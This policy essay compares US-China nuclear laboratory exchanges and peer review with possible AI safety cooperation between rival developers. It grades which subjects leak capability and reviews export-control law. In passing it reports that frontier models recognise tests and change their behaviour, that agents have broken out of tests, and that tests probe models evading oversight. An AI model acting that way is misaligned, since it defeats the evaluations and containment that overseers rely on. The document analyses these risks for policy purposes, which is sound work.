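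After the Soviet collapse, both sides feared a loss of control over thousands of nuclear weapons and enough material for tens of thousands more. Russian scientists raised the dangers themselves at a meeting in Moscow in 1992, according to *Cooperation of U.S., Russian Scientists Helped Avoid Nuclear Catastrophe*, an article from CISAC, Hecker's research centre at Stanford University. For the moment, Americans had less reason to worry about Russian intentions. American and Chinese AI developers would start with far more suspicion of each other's governments.

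Because American money also supported the work in Russia, the improvements there do not show what visits alone would have achieved. *The Cox Committee Report* (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999), a Stanford critique of a congressional inquiry into Chinese espionage, says part of the aim was to keep impoverished weapons scientists from selling their skills elsewhere.

Most of what is known about this cooperation comes from participants who were proud of it. Their accounts are good evidence that the scientists came to trust each other, but it is harder to show that this trust spread to their governments, which became adversaries again. An American who had seen that Russians guarded their plutonium well would still have had no reason to worry less about Ukraine.

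### A rock collector at Lop Nur

American and Chinese weapons scientists met earlier and with less planning. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) reports that a 12-member Chinese scientific delegation spent two days at Los Alamos in July 1978. One of the visitors was Yang Fujia, a Fudan University physicist whose connection with China's weapons programme was little known even in China.

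The following January, Harold Agnew, the director of Los Alamos, had dinner at a reception in Washington with a physicist he knew as K. C. Wang. When asked about his interests, Agnew said "defense science". He did not know that Wang, whose full name was Wang Ganchang, had led the experimental work on China's atomic bomb. Yang then invited Agnew to China. By the time Agnew went, in 1980, he had left Los Alamos to run the company General Atomics. He agreed to visit again only if he could see Lop Nur, the desert site where China tested its weapons. Hecker writes that no Westerner had been there before.

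Agnew walked through the tunnels, watched the drilling and told his hosts that he was interested in geology. They let him take some rock cores home, and he gave them to American colleagues who wanted to know how the ground carried the shock of an explosion. This knowledge helps scientists estimate the size of a nuclear test more accurately from distant seismic readings. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2026), visitors from an American weapons laboratory and the Energy Department saw nearly all of China's nuclear weapon facilities, and what they learned about the rock and the depth of the tunnels later helped the United States estimate the yields of Chinese weapons.

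The Chinese hosts gave a visitor some stones that helped Americans measure Chinese weapons, an example of the danger that Coe and Vaynman describe. An AI developer could make the same mistake without showing anyone a model. For instance, a chart of how long its safety tests take might help a rival work out the developer's computing power.

Johnston and colleagues write that the Americans had no particular purpose in the early contacts beyond learning about a programme that outsiders knew little about. The contacts introduced Americans to a younger generation of Chinese weapons scientists. The two countries were then aligned against the Soviet Union, which made the risk easier to accept. The contacts stopped after the Chinese government crushed the Tiananmen Square protests in June 1989.

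### The exchange of 1994 to 1999

In February 1994 six senior officials from China's nuclear complex toured the three American nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. That July Robert Einhorn, a deputy assistant secretary of state, asked the Energy Department to set up regular scientific contacts, limited at first to arms control and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. In January 1995 the laboratories formally proposed contacts to the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons, and the academy accepted. The American government wanted China to join the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, then under negotiation, and feared that Chinese organisations were supplying Pakistan's nuclear programme.

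*The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle, 1998) sets out the aims the two sides agreed on. They would work together on arms control technology, form lasting professional relationships, and look for ways to build trust by sharing information about how nuclear facilities operate, while protecting each country's security. This is close to what advocates of peer review between AI developers would want. Prindle managed the China projects at Sandia, so her account is well informed but not neutral.

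The programme was small, but its precautions were elaborate. At its peak it paid for the equivalent of two full-time scientists at each American laboratory, and each country covered its own costs. Marco Di Capua, the physicist responsible for Chinese affairs in Livermore's arms control group, describes the precautions in a chapter of the assessment by Johnston and colleagues. Officials from the State, Energy and Defense departments, the White House and the arms control agency had to approve every subject. Counterintelligence staff checked the backgrounds of Chinese visitors. The only classified area the visitors could enter was the director's office, which was allowed for reasons of protocol.

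Americans who went to China travelled as a group, brought their own interpreters and spoke English even if they knew Chinese. Counterintelligence staff briefed them before they left and questioned them when they returned. The American embassy approved each trip, and its cables about the results circulated widely in Washington. The visitors were therefore reporting to their government, which WANO's confidentiality rule prevents. They could do so because the two sides discussed agreed technical subjects and did not examine each other's faults.

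The main joint project was a demonstration of how to guard and keep track of nuclear material. It opened on 21 July 1998 in a vault-like room containing real nuclear material at the China Institute of Atomic Energy, a civilian research centre about 45 kilometres from Beijing. The Chinese supplied the room, the material and measuring instruments, and the Americans supplied sensors, an alarm display and accounting software. Scientists from both countries also wrote a bilingual guide to the subject.

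The demonstration showed that Chinese specialists could work with modern equipment and that some were keen to do so, but not how well China protected material where it made weapons. Late in 1998 the two sides drew up a preliminary schedule for using one of the techniques at a Chinese fuel plant. Americans would have learned more about everyday practice there, but later events prevented this.

In August 1997 the Americans also ran a workshop in Beijing on how weapons scientists help their government control nuclear exports. Eighteen Chinese scientists travelled 28 hours from Mianyang, in the south-west, to attend. China issued new rules on nuclear exports the same week, so the workshop could not have prompted the rules, though it may have helped the people who had to apply them.

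Some proposals failed. In 1996 the Americans suggested studying the vibrations from mining in both countries, so that scientists monitoring the test ban would not mistake a mine blast for a bomb. The Northwest Institute of Nuclear Technology, which had run China's nuclear tests, declined. Prindle writes that it feared the data might let outsiders calculate the yields of past explosions. The fear was reasonable, given the use Americans made of the rock at Lop Nur.

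Two years later the same institute was listed as a partner in joint seismic work on the test ban. This is some evidence that repeated contact had made a cautious organisation more willing to cooperate. But China had signed the treaty in September 1996, after the Americans first made their proposal, and had made the institute responsible for its monitoring stations. The institute therefore also had a new reason to want the work.

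### The Cox report

In June 1998 the House of Representatives created a committee, led by Christopher Cox, a Republican, to investigate whether American satellite companies had helped China's missile programme. In October the committee also began to investigate the weapons laboratories. Its members unanimously approved a classified report on 30 December and released a declassified version on 25 May 1999, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Technology Acquisitions*. They concluded that China had stolen secrets about the W88, the newest American nuclear warhead, and six other warheads.

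The committee also criticised the exchange, in a passage that *The Cox Report and the US* (Di Capua, 1999) quotes. It alleged that senior managers of the Chinese academy made at least two trips to American weapons laboratories in the mid-to-late 1990s to collect intelligence. It said that visits and conferences let Chinese scientists meet Americans outside official sessions and made it easier to target those who knew about weapons. The committee noted the laboratories' claim that both sides gained, but complained that the government had never properly compared the risks with the benefits.

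There is good evidence that China obtained American secrets by espionage. In April 1999 the American intelligence agencies concluded that it had, and that the information had probably sped up its work on future weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China*, a report last updated in 2006. In 1995 they had learned of a secret Chinese document from 1988 that contained designs similar to the American W88 warhead. An expert panel under a retired admiral, David Jeremiah, was less sure how much espionage had contributed compared with publications, conferences and China's own research. China's foreign ministry spokesman, Zhu Bangzao, denied the allegations on 27 May 1999, saying that China "has never stolen any nuclear secrets from any country", as the Arms Control Association reported.

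The evidence that the exchange helped is much weaker. Investigators thought that the W88 information had leaked between 1984 and 1988, at least six years before the exchange began. That timing does not rule out the looser contacts of the 1980s as a source of leaks. Peter Lee, an American scientist, admitted in 1997 that on a trip to China in January 1985 he had told Chinese nuclear scientists about his classified work at Los Alamos. His lawyer said he had been trying to help the scientists and improve his own reputation. Nobody charged him with espionage, but this was the kind of disclosure that security officials fear from friendly professional contact.

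Lee had also lectured in May 1997 on tracking submarines by radar, which he had worked on for the defence contractor TRW. He disclosed the sensitive information at the Beijing institute that would host the export control workshop three months later. His trip shows that one of the Chinese partners in the exchange received sensitive American information by another route. The Congressional Research Service does not link the trip to the exchange, so the trip is not evidence that the exchange itself leaked information.

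The best-known suspect was Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at Los Alamos. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage. He spent nine months in jail and pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling defence information, and the judge apologised to him. By 2000 the FBI had shifted its investigation to the Defense Department and its contractors.

The committee took up nuclear weapons only two months before its deadline and gave them 35 of its report's roughly 900 pages. In the Arms Control Association's *Keep the Facts of the Cox Report in Perspective*, John Spratt, a Democrat on the committee, called the record on the nuclear losses much thinner than the one on satellites. Di Capua wrote that participants in the exchange never came close to discussing anything that could help China's weapons programme. He had a stake in defending the exchange, and part of the committee's evidence is still secret, but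 the public record contains no example that contradicts him.

Wolfgang Panofsky, a physicist who had welcomed Chinese scientists to his Stanford laboratory in the 1970s, objected that the committee had considered the drawbacks of scientific contact without weighing them against the benefits (Panofsky, in *Assessing the Cost vs. Benefit Of U.S.-Chinese Scientific Cooperation*). The committee had itself criticized the government for never making that comparison.

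The exchange stopped before the public could read the report. In February 1999, after the White House released some of its conclusions, the Chinese test institute told the Americans that joint work on the test ban would have to wait for a better time. The atomic energy institute postponed an American visit. Sha Zukang, head of arms control at China's foreign ministry, withdrew from a meeting at Sandia because he thought a Chinese official at an American weapons laboratory would inflame passions further.

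The precautions had satisfied the executive branch, but the group that supervised the exchange had no members from Congress. American legislators already hear that Chinese companies are copying American models. If they learned from a newspaper that an American developer had spent two weeks with engineers from one of those companies, they would not be reassured that the developer's lawyers had approved it. A developer would do better to tell legislators before the first visit, although some would then try to stop it.

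### What the visitors brought home

Chinese participants in the export control workshop said they now understood how the American government, its laboratories and its technical experts divided the work. A representative of the weapons academy wanted a similar role for his institution, because it knew which technologies were critical and "the government has to listen to us". He was partly seeking influence in Beijing, but his response also suggests that contact can strengthen the people in a rival country who want tighter controls.

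The American embassy valued the workshop because it offered the "only inroad" to the military side of China's nuclear industry. Such access gives Americans a reason to want contact and Chinese security officials a reason to worry about it. Prindle thought the exchange had given Americans a unique understanding of China's nuclear complex, but she admitted that passing this knowledge on at home was a challenge and asked for more ways to do so. The supervising officials met the scientists regularly, but much of Washington did not and heard about the exchange mainly through the espionage scandal.

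In April 1999, President Bill Clinton claimed that engagement had made the United States safer. He said that partly because of it, China had "at best, only marginally increased its deployed nuclear threat in the last 15 years" and still had fewer than two dozen long-range nuclear weapons, against more than 6,000 American ones. But he was defending his policy at the height of the scandal, and China had other reasons to keep its force small, including cost.

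That restraint did not last. Hecker wrote in July 2026 that China was moving towards near-parity with the United States and Russia as a nuclear power, to Washington's dismay. He still thinks cooperation was worthwhile, because it helped China develop a modern nuclear regulator, protect its materials better and become a more responsible nuclear state. American contact may have made an accident or theft of nuclear material in China less likely without limiting the number of warheads China later built. An AI exchange that succeeded in the same way would better protect Washington against a Chinese laboratory's mistakes but would not reduce its fear of that laboratory's best model.

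Hui Zhang, a Chinese nuclear specialist at Harvard, urged the two governments to restart the exchange between their laboratories in an article for Pacific Forum (2019). In 2016 the governments had opened a joint centre outside Beijing for training and research in nuclear security, the less sensitive part of the subject. Official cooperation there has since broken down too, according to NTI (2026), an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers. In July 2026 the centre instead hosted a two-day unofficial, or Track II, dialogue on nuclear security.

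## Which safety subjects can be discussed without strengthening a rival

AI developers would have to consider what discussing a subject might reveal before raising it with a rival's engineers. China's nuclear test institute made this kind of judgment when it declined to study mining vibrations.

### How an exchange can leak

The usual worry is capability spillover, meaning that safety research can also make models more capable. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and the model is trained to give the kind they prefer. This makes the model less likely to do something harmful. Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, a brief for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, point out that it can also make the model more useful to its owner for any purpose.

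An engineer can also give away a weakness. Explaining how a company protects its models from theft reveals which defenses a thief must get past, and perhaps which ones are missing. Guest and Williams worry about this between countries too, because a country that reveals that the AI in its power grid or water supply is fragile shows its rivals what to attack.

Some safety tests contain dangerous knowledge. To test whether a model can help make a pathogen, testers need to know which steps are hard and have questions that a weapon-maker would want answered. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) point out in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that studying how AI might attack a country's digital infrastructure can require detailed knowledge of that infrastructure. A good test also lets anyone seeking a dangerous capability measure their progress towards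 it.

Engineers can reveal how strong an unreleased model is without mentioning it. If an engineer says that last year's hacking tests have become too easy, the listener can infer that this year's model is better at hacking. Guest and Williams call this "unintended capabilities disclosure". They think it could happen because people volunteer information to build trust, or because it is difficult to discuss what a company is researching without hinting at what it can already do. A rival that knows more about a country's military AI might also act more boldly against that country.

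Whether such disclosure would make the race more dangerous is unclear. Guest and Williams cite two formal models. In the earlier one, more disclosure makes the race more dangerous, but in the later one it does so only if a small lead greatly improves a developer's chance of getting the new technology first.

Working together also creates an opportunity for sabotage, which would worry the same security officials who worry about leaks. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of a rival hiding a backdoor in software the two sides wrote together.

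### Better brakes and faster driving

*How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security*, a January 2025 commentary from the American policy research organisation RAND, supports talking to China but urges caution on technical subjects. It argues that the United States may one day need Chinese cooperation, for instance if the failure of an autonomous military system sets off a crisis, and that cooperating will be easier if specialists from the two countries already know each other. But it also argues that much of what specialists know about safety would help China build stronger AI.

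RLHF can train a model to respect freedom and equality or to follow Communist Party ideology, so it is useful to both sides. A test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks can also be used to train a model to be better at them.

RAND's least obvious example is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Researchers hope it will provide evidence that a system is safe enough for its intended use. In a few cases, however, their discoveries have inspired new designs for the basic building blocks of AI systems. The resulting systems were more efficient but no safer, and efficiency matters most to developers who are short of advanced chips, as Chinese ones are. RAND does not name a design, but Guest and Williams mention one called Hyena. They say that safety-motivated interpretability work "seems to have contributed" to helping models handle longer texts. This spillover is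 plausible, but the evidence for it is limited to a handful of cases.

RAND's broader argument is that, even if no secret escapes, China might use more controllable AI in more dangerous places, just as better seatbelts and brakes can encourage a driver to go faster. RAND describes three possible results. China could become a more formidable competitor. Its armed forces could adopt slightly safer but still unreliable systems, one of which could start a crisis. Or an accident in an important civilian system could spread beyond China's borders.

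RAND's argument is a good reason to be careful about sharing training methods, but a much weaker reason to withhold safeguards against misuse by terrorists. An army that does not trust a model to follow orders may hold back from using it, so a method that makes models obey more reliably could remove a restraint. A filter that stops the public from getting help with a pathogen gives the army no such reason to adopt models faster.

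In an article for Carnegie nearly 18 months later, Sheehan does not mention RAND, but he answers much of this by arguing that even an adversary should have a technique that makes a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable. He wants anyone running such exchanges to watch that balance closely. He is most interested in tests for new dangers, such as a model's ability to discover novel pathogens or deliberately evade human control.

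RAND's point about brakes also applies to his example. If "25% safer" means 25% fewer accidents for the same amount of use, total accidents still fall unless the rival responds by using the model at least a third more, since three-quarters of the accident rate times four-thirds of the use equals the original total. The benefit disappears sooner if the extra use is in riskier places, such as weapons. The 2% gain in capability matters less here than how much more the owner would trust the model, which nobody has measured.

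RAND concludes that the United States should favour non-technical subjects, such as frameworks for managing risk, the thresholds at which a model becomes a serious concern, and the experience of running a government safety institute. It concedes that discussing some of these could also have the brakes effect, but they generally wouldn't involve the most sensitive technical details. Americans could also learn from such discussions, for example about incident reporting. All three Chinese AI regulations in force at the time required it in some form, and the United States had less experience with it.

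### Locks on nuclear weapons

Both sides of this argument use permissive action links as an example. These devices prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon, and the United States shared their basic designs with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding examined transfers of nuclear safety and security technology in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024). Bucknall and colleagues, citing Ding, write that sharing was possible because both countries saw the benefit of preventing an accidental escalation, and because the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about weapons.

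That explanation also implies a limit, because an American could not have explained a lock that depended on the warhead's design without explaining part of the warhead. The same distinction applies to guarding nuclear material. At the 1998 demonstration near Beijing, the American sensors and alarm display could monitor a vault without anyone discussing how to make a bomb from its contents.

The United States did not share the locks with Pakistan. According to RAND, American policymakers feared that better control over launch would lead Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness, increasing the overall danger. RAND also says that a lack of earlier contact hindered sharing with both Pakistan and China, although circumstances tended to favour it. So even if the Americans could explain a safeguard without giving away a design, they also had to believe that the recipient would not use it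 to take more risks, and it helped if the specialists already knew each other.

Some AI safeguards, like the early locks on nuclear weapons, are separate from what they control. Examples are a filter that checks a model's answers before the user sees them and a system that limits which files an agent can open. Engineers can explain how either works in principle without saying how they trained the model. Alignment training, which shapes a model's goals and behaviour, is more like a lock built into the warhead, because it changes the model itself and uses many of the same methods that make the model useful.

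### The comparison by Bucknall and colleagues

Bucknall and colleagues compared four areas in which rivals had begun to cooperate or prominent people had urged them to. For each area, they asked whether cooperation would advance AI capabilities worldwide, help a rival more than oneself, expose other sensitive information, or give someone an opportunity to do harm. They graded each risk on a scale from minimal to moderate.

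Shared protocols, meaning written procedures and good practice, received the best rating, with minimal risk on all four questions. Writing a protocol mostly organises existing knowledge, so nobody has to reveal anything new. The main danger is political. Chinese participants have promoted international technical standards that favour Chinese companies, though Bucknall and colleagues consider such misuse the exception.

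Verification came second. It covers ways to prove claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power a company used to train it. The two sides can agree beforehand what a verification tool may reveal, as in the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. The risks rise to "minimal/moderate" when the tool depends on knowledge of a rival's chips or when an inspector enters a data centre and sees its security systems. Bucknall and colleagues propose developing such tools in public and paying outsiders to find hidden flaws.

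Evaluations are among the riskier subjects to discuss because testers try to get a model to perform as well as it can, and their techniques can also improve a product. For example, telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and developers now build that instruction into some reasoning models. Tests on weapons or cyberattacks also involve specialist knowledge, so discussing them carries a moderate risk of exposing sensitive information. Tests of whether a model makes false or biased statements usually don't carry that risk.

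Shared infrastructure, such as computers for safety research, did slightly worse than evaluations. A partner could use the machines to build something dangerous, though the others would be more likely to notice than if it used its own.

These grades are useful for deciding what to discuss first, but they are the authors' judgements, not measurements of past leaks. None of the 22 authors listed an affiliation with a frontier developer or a Chinese institution, so the people who hold the secrets might grade the subjects differently. The paper also leaves out the specific benefits of cooperating in each area, and a subject can be safe to discuss because it hardly matters.

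Still, the comparison shows that RAND's line between technical and non-technical subjects is too simple. Verification is highly technical, but it was nearly as safe to discuss as protocols. A conversation about company procedures could reveal a great deal if someone used an unreleased model as an example.

The closest thing to a successor is *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in July 2026 after a meeting in Singapore that May. Its more than 100 contributors came from 13 countries and included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. It adopts the idea of "areas of mutual interest", where developers risk little by working together, and compares this cooperation to Boeing and Airbus sharing safety information. Its examples include some verification tools, standards for managing risk, and the thresholds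 at which a danger becomes unacceptable.

The Singapore document also includes risk evaluations among these areas, although Bucknall and colleagues considered evaluations harder. It does not rate the risk of leaks from discussing each subject, and it makes an exception for sensitive intellectual property, which covers most of the difficult cases. But it is better evidence than the 2025 paper of what people inside the companies will publicly endorse.

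Diplomacy experts often prefer technically sensitive subjects. Kimmel's panel of thirteen gave some of its highest combined scores for feasibility and value to chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats, and to biosecurity controls on models. Kimmel attributes this to the two sides being able to discuss these threats technically and their governments' interests generally aligning. Some of the twelve subjects the panel rated came from *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), a study of more than 40 policy and corporate documents. Such documents can show what both countries worry about, but not which information they can safely share.

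### Eight subjects compared

A subject is low risk if engineers can discuss it fairly freely in a prepared conversation, moderate risk if they need to agree in advance which details to leave out, and high risk if a useful discussion would almost certainly give a rival something it could use.

Risk of strengthening a rival through a prepared conversation

| Subject | What engineers would share | What could leak | Grade and reason |
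|---|---|---|---|
| Incident definitions and reports | What counts as an incident, how serious it was, its general cause | A weakness that is still open; what an unreleased model managed to do | Low for definitions; moderate for reports, which should wait until the developer has fixed the fault |
| Organisational procedures | Who can stop a release, how staff raise concerns, how managers assess risk | Release dates, staffing, research priorities | Low, because the procedures make sense without technical detail |
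| Evaluation methods | How to design tests, record them and check that they are reliable | Ways to get more out of a model; weapons or hacking knowledge; the best model's scores | Moderate in general; high for the contents of biological and cyber tests |
| Containment of agents under test | General principles, such as limited permissions, activity logs and a human's power to stop the agent | Gaps in a particular developer's defences | Low for principles; high for the details of a working system |
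| Alignment training | The behaviour a developer wants and the kinds of failure that remain | Training methods that make a model more useful and obedient | High, because the safety method is also a product method |
| Interpretability | Ways to examine a model, demonstrated on one that is already public | Ideas for more efficient designs; the structure of an unreleased model | Moderate for public models; high for unreleased ones |
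| Protection of model weights | Standards, types of attacker, ways for an outsider to check security | The route past a developer's actual defences | Low for standards; high for the measures in use |
| Tools for verifying agreements | Ways to prove a claim about chips or a training run | Details of hardware; hidden backdoors | Low to moderate, depending on how much the tool needs to know about the hardware |

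The grades for procedures, evaluations and verification fairly closely follow the reasoning of Bucknall and colleagues, who did not grade alignment training or interpretability. For those two subjects, the best guides are the arguments of RAND and of Guest and Williams.

Sharing incident reports is slightly riskier than it seems. When an agent breaks out of a test, a full account describes both the security flaw it found and the skill it needed to find it. Developers could share the general lesson quickly and the technical account after fixing the flaw, but a rival could still learn something about the agent from that account. Agreeing on a common definition of an incident requires no secrets, and Bucknall and colleagues think such a definition would let the two countries' reporting systems work together.

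Some evaluation subjects are safer to discuss than the overall grade suggests. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, some frontier models can now recognise when they are being tested, and they change their behaviour. Apollo Research, an outside testing group, found so much of this in an Anthropic model that it concluded its tests could not give reliable evidence of the model's alignment. Chinese and American developers both need to detect this behaviour, and an engineer can explain how to look for it without revealing any test questions about weapons. The exact tests should still stay private, because a model that has seen the questions in training will score too well.

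Testing whether a model can escape human oversight is a harder case. Guest and Williams include even the technical details of such tests among their lower-risk subjects, but Sheehan regards technical talks about them as delicate. A sensible compromise would be to discuss how to design and judge the tests but leave out the strategies that drew the strongest performance from a model.

Despite the high grade for alignment training, Guest and Williams suggest sharing alignment work that addresses narrower problems and adds little capability, such as keeping systems safe when they interact with each other, preventing them from seeking excessive influence, and detecting behaviour that looks hazardous. A rival can also already read published research, though an expert who explains why a published method works may still save the rival some time.

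The American and Chinese governments may have mixed feelings about protecting model weights. Both would like to keep criminals and terrorists from stealing a powerful model, but each may also want its own spies to be able to steal the other's. Bucknall and colleagues think rivals could develop common standards and ways for an outsider to check that they are met without access to the weights, as inspectors do with nuclear material. The locks, passwords and alarms would stay secret.

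All these grades would be worse for a visit like WANO's. Guest and Williams consider only what might leak through the topics on an agenda, and leave out the risk of espionage against people who attend a meeting. A reviewer who spends two weeks in an office also overhears conversations, sees screens and learns who works on what. Peer review is informative because reviewers watch people at work, so a host that hid everything sensitive would also hide much of the evidence. Procedures would be affected least, because a reviewer could follow how a team handles a reported fault in an older, public model.

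### How much there is to lose

The damage from a leak depends partly on the size of the lead. Before the May 2026 summit, McGuire put the American lead at eight months, and Mallaby has put it at six. The Singapore document estimated in July that open models were 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability. That range doesn't measure the gap between countries, because American companies also release open models and a Chinese company can keep its best model private. Outsiders can compare only the models they can test, so the gap between unreleased models could be larger or smaller than any of these figures.

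A leak that saved Chinese developers one month would cut an eight-month lead by an eighth, or a three-month lead by a third. RAND accepts that Chinese researchers would probably discover most American technical secrets eventually, but argues that even a few months could be an important advantage, especially if progress at the leading laboratories speeds up. A month's lead would then amount to more progress than it does now.

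The risk of discussing safety work also depends on why American developers are ahead. If China's shortage of chips explains most of the gap, engineers cannot close it by talking, and a Chinese developer would gain little from a method that needs enormous computing power. It would gain more from a method that saves it, so RAND's interpretability example deserves attention even though such cases are rare.

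Chinese developers also have something to lose, because an American company could apply their methods of saving computing power to many more chips and might widen its lead. Beijing's security officials therefore have their own reasons to keep the discussions general.

A short lead also limits what Americans gain by keeping a safeguard to themselves. The Singapore document reports that scientists broadly expect hacking ability like that of Anthropic's Mythos to spread, in some cases through open models with ineffective safeguards, and to cause disruption within months. It adds that some developers are close to releasing open models about as capable in biology as models whose makers can no longer rule out a high risk of misuse. If the United States withholds a safeguard for eight months and an equally strong Chinese model appears in that time, that model may come out without the safeguard,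 and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

The case for sharing is strongest for safeguards that developers must apply before release. One is removing weapons-related material from training data, which the Singapore document describes as currently the hardest safeguard to strip out of an open model. Removing knowledge from a model should add little to its capability. But a detailed list of what to remove would show a weapon-maker what to look for, so engineers would do better to compare how they build and check their filters without exchanging the lists.

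## What American and Chinese law forbids

An American and a Chinese engineer who compared their training-data filters might break the law even if they revealed very little to each other. The Energy Department partly solved this problem for American nuclear engineers in 1993, when it created a faster way to approve safety work at foreign reactors. AI developers have no equivalent, so their lawyers have to apply general rules on software, technical knowledge and personal data that were not written with peer-review visits in mind.

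### The safety route in nuclear export law

The Energy Department's Part 810 rules govern giving nuclear technology and assistance to foreigners. Assistance includes training, consulting and working knowledge, so an engineer can break the rules just by giving advice. The rules cover power reactors as well as uranium enrichment, because reactors produce plutonium.

American companies can do most reactor work for countries on an approved list without asking first. China and Russia are not on the list, so work for them normally needs specific permission from the Energy Secretary. In *Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy Activities* (2013), a proposal to revise the rules, the Department of Energy explained that it thought neither country had been open enough about where its civilian nuclear programme ended and its military one began. The department had still approved numerous exports to both and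 expected to approve more.

The 2021 edition of Part 810, the Department of Energy's *Assistance To Foreign Atomic Energy Activities*, exempts publicly available information and the results of fundamental research, which scientists ordinarily publish. An American can therefore discuss a published accident report with anyone.

*§ 810.6 Generally authorized activities*, in the eCFR text in force in June 2026, separately allows private Americans to help existing civilian reactors abroad with operational safety if the Energy Department approves in writing within 45 days of receiving notice. The reactor must be under safeguards, which are checks that nobody diverts its material to weapons. The applicant must also name the safety standards that the help will address.

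The rules define operational safety as "the capability of a reactor to be operated in a manner that complies with" national or widely accepted international standards on runaway chain reactions, releases of radioactivity, and the exposure of staff and neighbours to radiation. The definition fits WANO's work well because it covers running a reactor rather than designing one.

In an emergency that threatens people outside the plant and cannot be dealt with in another way, Americans may act unless the Energy Department objects within 48 hours. In ordinary cases, the department's silence does not count as permission. A separate provision covers exchange programmes that the State Department approves after consulting the Energy Department.

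In 2011 the department proposed to abolish the ordinary safety route. Companies objected that this would discourage cooperation, and some pointed to the international teams that WANO and the American industry's own reviewing body send to compare plants. The department kept the route in its 2013 proposal, but complained that companies had used it "very seldom" in 20 years and that many requests had not tied the proposed help to any established safety standard. It was happier with the emergency route, which had allowed American companies to respond quickly when Japan asked for help after the Fukushima accident.

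### Whether American reviewers use it

The public record does not show which provision American reviewers rely on in Russia or China. The companies' objections suggest they thought the safety route mattered to peer review. But Americans visited many plants in the former Soviet Union between 1993 and 2013, and if companies seldom used that route then, most visitors probably had another legal basis. The State Department may have approved some visits as exchanges, and the Energy Secretary may have given specific permission for others.

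Company lawyers may also have decided that most of a review needs no permission. Part 810's rules on reactors cover equipment in or attached to the reactor vessel, equipment that controls the power level, and parts that contain or control the main coolant. A reviewer who criticises a fire drill or a training record is not sharing knowledge of any of these. Advice on managing reactivity, which WANO's guideline uses as an example of an area for improvement, is harder to separate from the equipment that controls the power level.

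The safety route may not even cover China. It applies only to work that involves no assistance requiring specific permission, and reactor work in a country off the approved list requires that permission. A literal reading would therefore exclude China. The law firm Steptoe (2023) wrote that exports of nuclear technology to China need a specific licence and do not qualify for any general authorisation. However, the Department of Energy explained in 2013 that it had created the route for countries that otherwise needed specific permission. The department's explanation is probably the better guide, because the route would have had little purpose if it excluded those countries.

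A company that is unsure can ask the department for advice. The department normally replies within 30 days, but only a written interpretation from its general counsel is binding.

The October 2018 policy that shut out CGN also made approval harder for other Chinese operators. According to the Nuclear Energy Institute's summary, *DOE Announces Restrictions on Commercial Nuclear Trade with China*, officials would presume denial for new technology transfers after 1 January 2018 and approval for extensions of permissions covering technology transferred before that date. The Congressional Research Service described better treatment for operational safety at Chinese companies other than CGN, but the institute's summary does not mention operational safety.

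NRC's *U.S. Policy Framework on Civil Nuclear Cooperation with China*, a parallel policy for equipment and materials, presumes approval for nuclear material sent to Chinese companies other than CGN. An American reviewer therefore has a plausible legal path to other Chinese operators' stations, but a much weaker one to CGN's Daya Bay or Taishan, unless the whole visit stays outside Part 810.

The rules also apply to foreigners who visit American plants. In comments on the 2011 proposal, companies asked the department to give blanket permission for whatever foreign visitors learn on plant tours. The department refused in its 2013 reply, saying that conveying controlled technical data on a tour is a transfer like any other.

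The law is clearer for Americans who join an IAEA mission than for those who join a WANO team. Part 810 gives general permission to the IAEA's full-time employees and to people whose IAEA work the State or Energy Department has approved, with the usual exceptions for the most sensitive technology. The rule doesn't mention WANO, so an American on a WANO team has to qualify under another provision.

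### Technical knowledge about AI

For AI, the closest American equivalent of Part 810 is the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers. They cover goods, software and technology. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that "technology" here means information needed to develop, produce or use something.

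An American who explains controlled technology to a Chinese citizen in San Francisco has made a deemed export, which the law treats as an export to China even though the information never left the country. The same is true if the Chinese citizen learns the technology by looking at a screen. Foreigners with permanent residence in the United States are exempt, so sharing controlled technology with many of the Chinese-born engineers at American companies is not a deemed export.

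The US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) do not cover published information, including papers, open conference talks and models that anyone can download. They also do not cover fundamental research if the researchers are free to publish the results.

A confidential review would fall outside both exclusions, because an AI developer that followed WANO's confidentiality rule would be sharing unpublished knowledge that it intended to keep unpublished. The nuclear rule allows private safety advice after officials have examined it. An AI developer can be sure that the exclusions apply only if it limits the conversation to things the public can already learn.

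Still, most unpublished knowledge that the EAR cover does not need a licence. Technology that is not on the Commerce Department's published list of sensitive items can usually go to an ordinary Chinese company without one. The main exceptions are for weapons and military intelligence. An American who knows that a Chinese laboratory works for military intelligence may need a licence even to give it ordinary help.

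A company could therefore usually explain how it schedules its safety tests or decides to delay a release without breaking the law. Developers cannot assume this will last, because in June 2026 Mayer Brown suggested that Commerce might yet publish a control specifying which AI model capabilities concern it.

Cybersecurity needs more care because Commerce's list includes some technology for developing software that breaks into computers. A red team that tests whether a model can hack may produce such technology. The entry exempts telling people about a software flaw so that they can repair it, and exchanging information with those responding to an attack. This exemption is the closest thing in the EAR to the nuclear safety route. It would help an American developer warn a Chinese one that an agent had broken into its systems, but would not cover two weeks of general discussion about how each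 company tests its agents.

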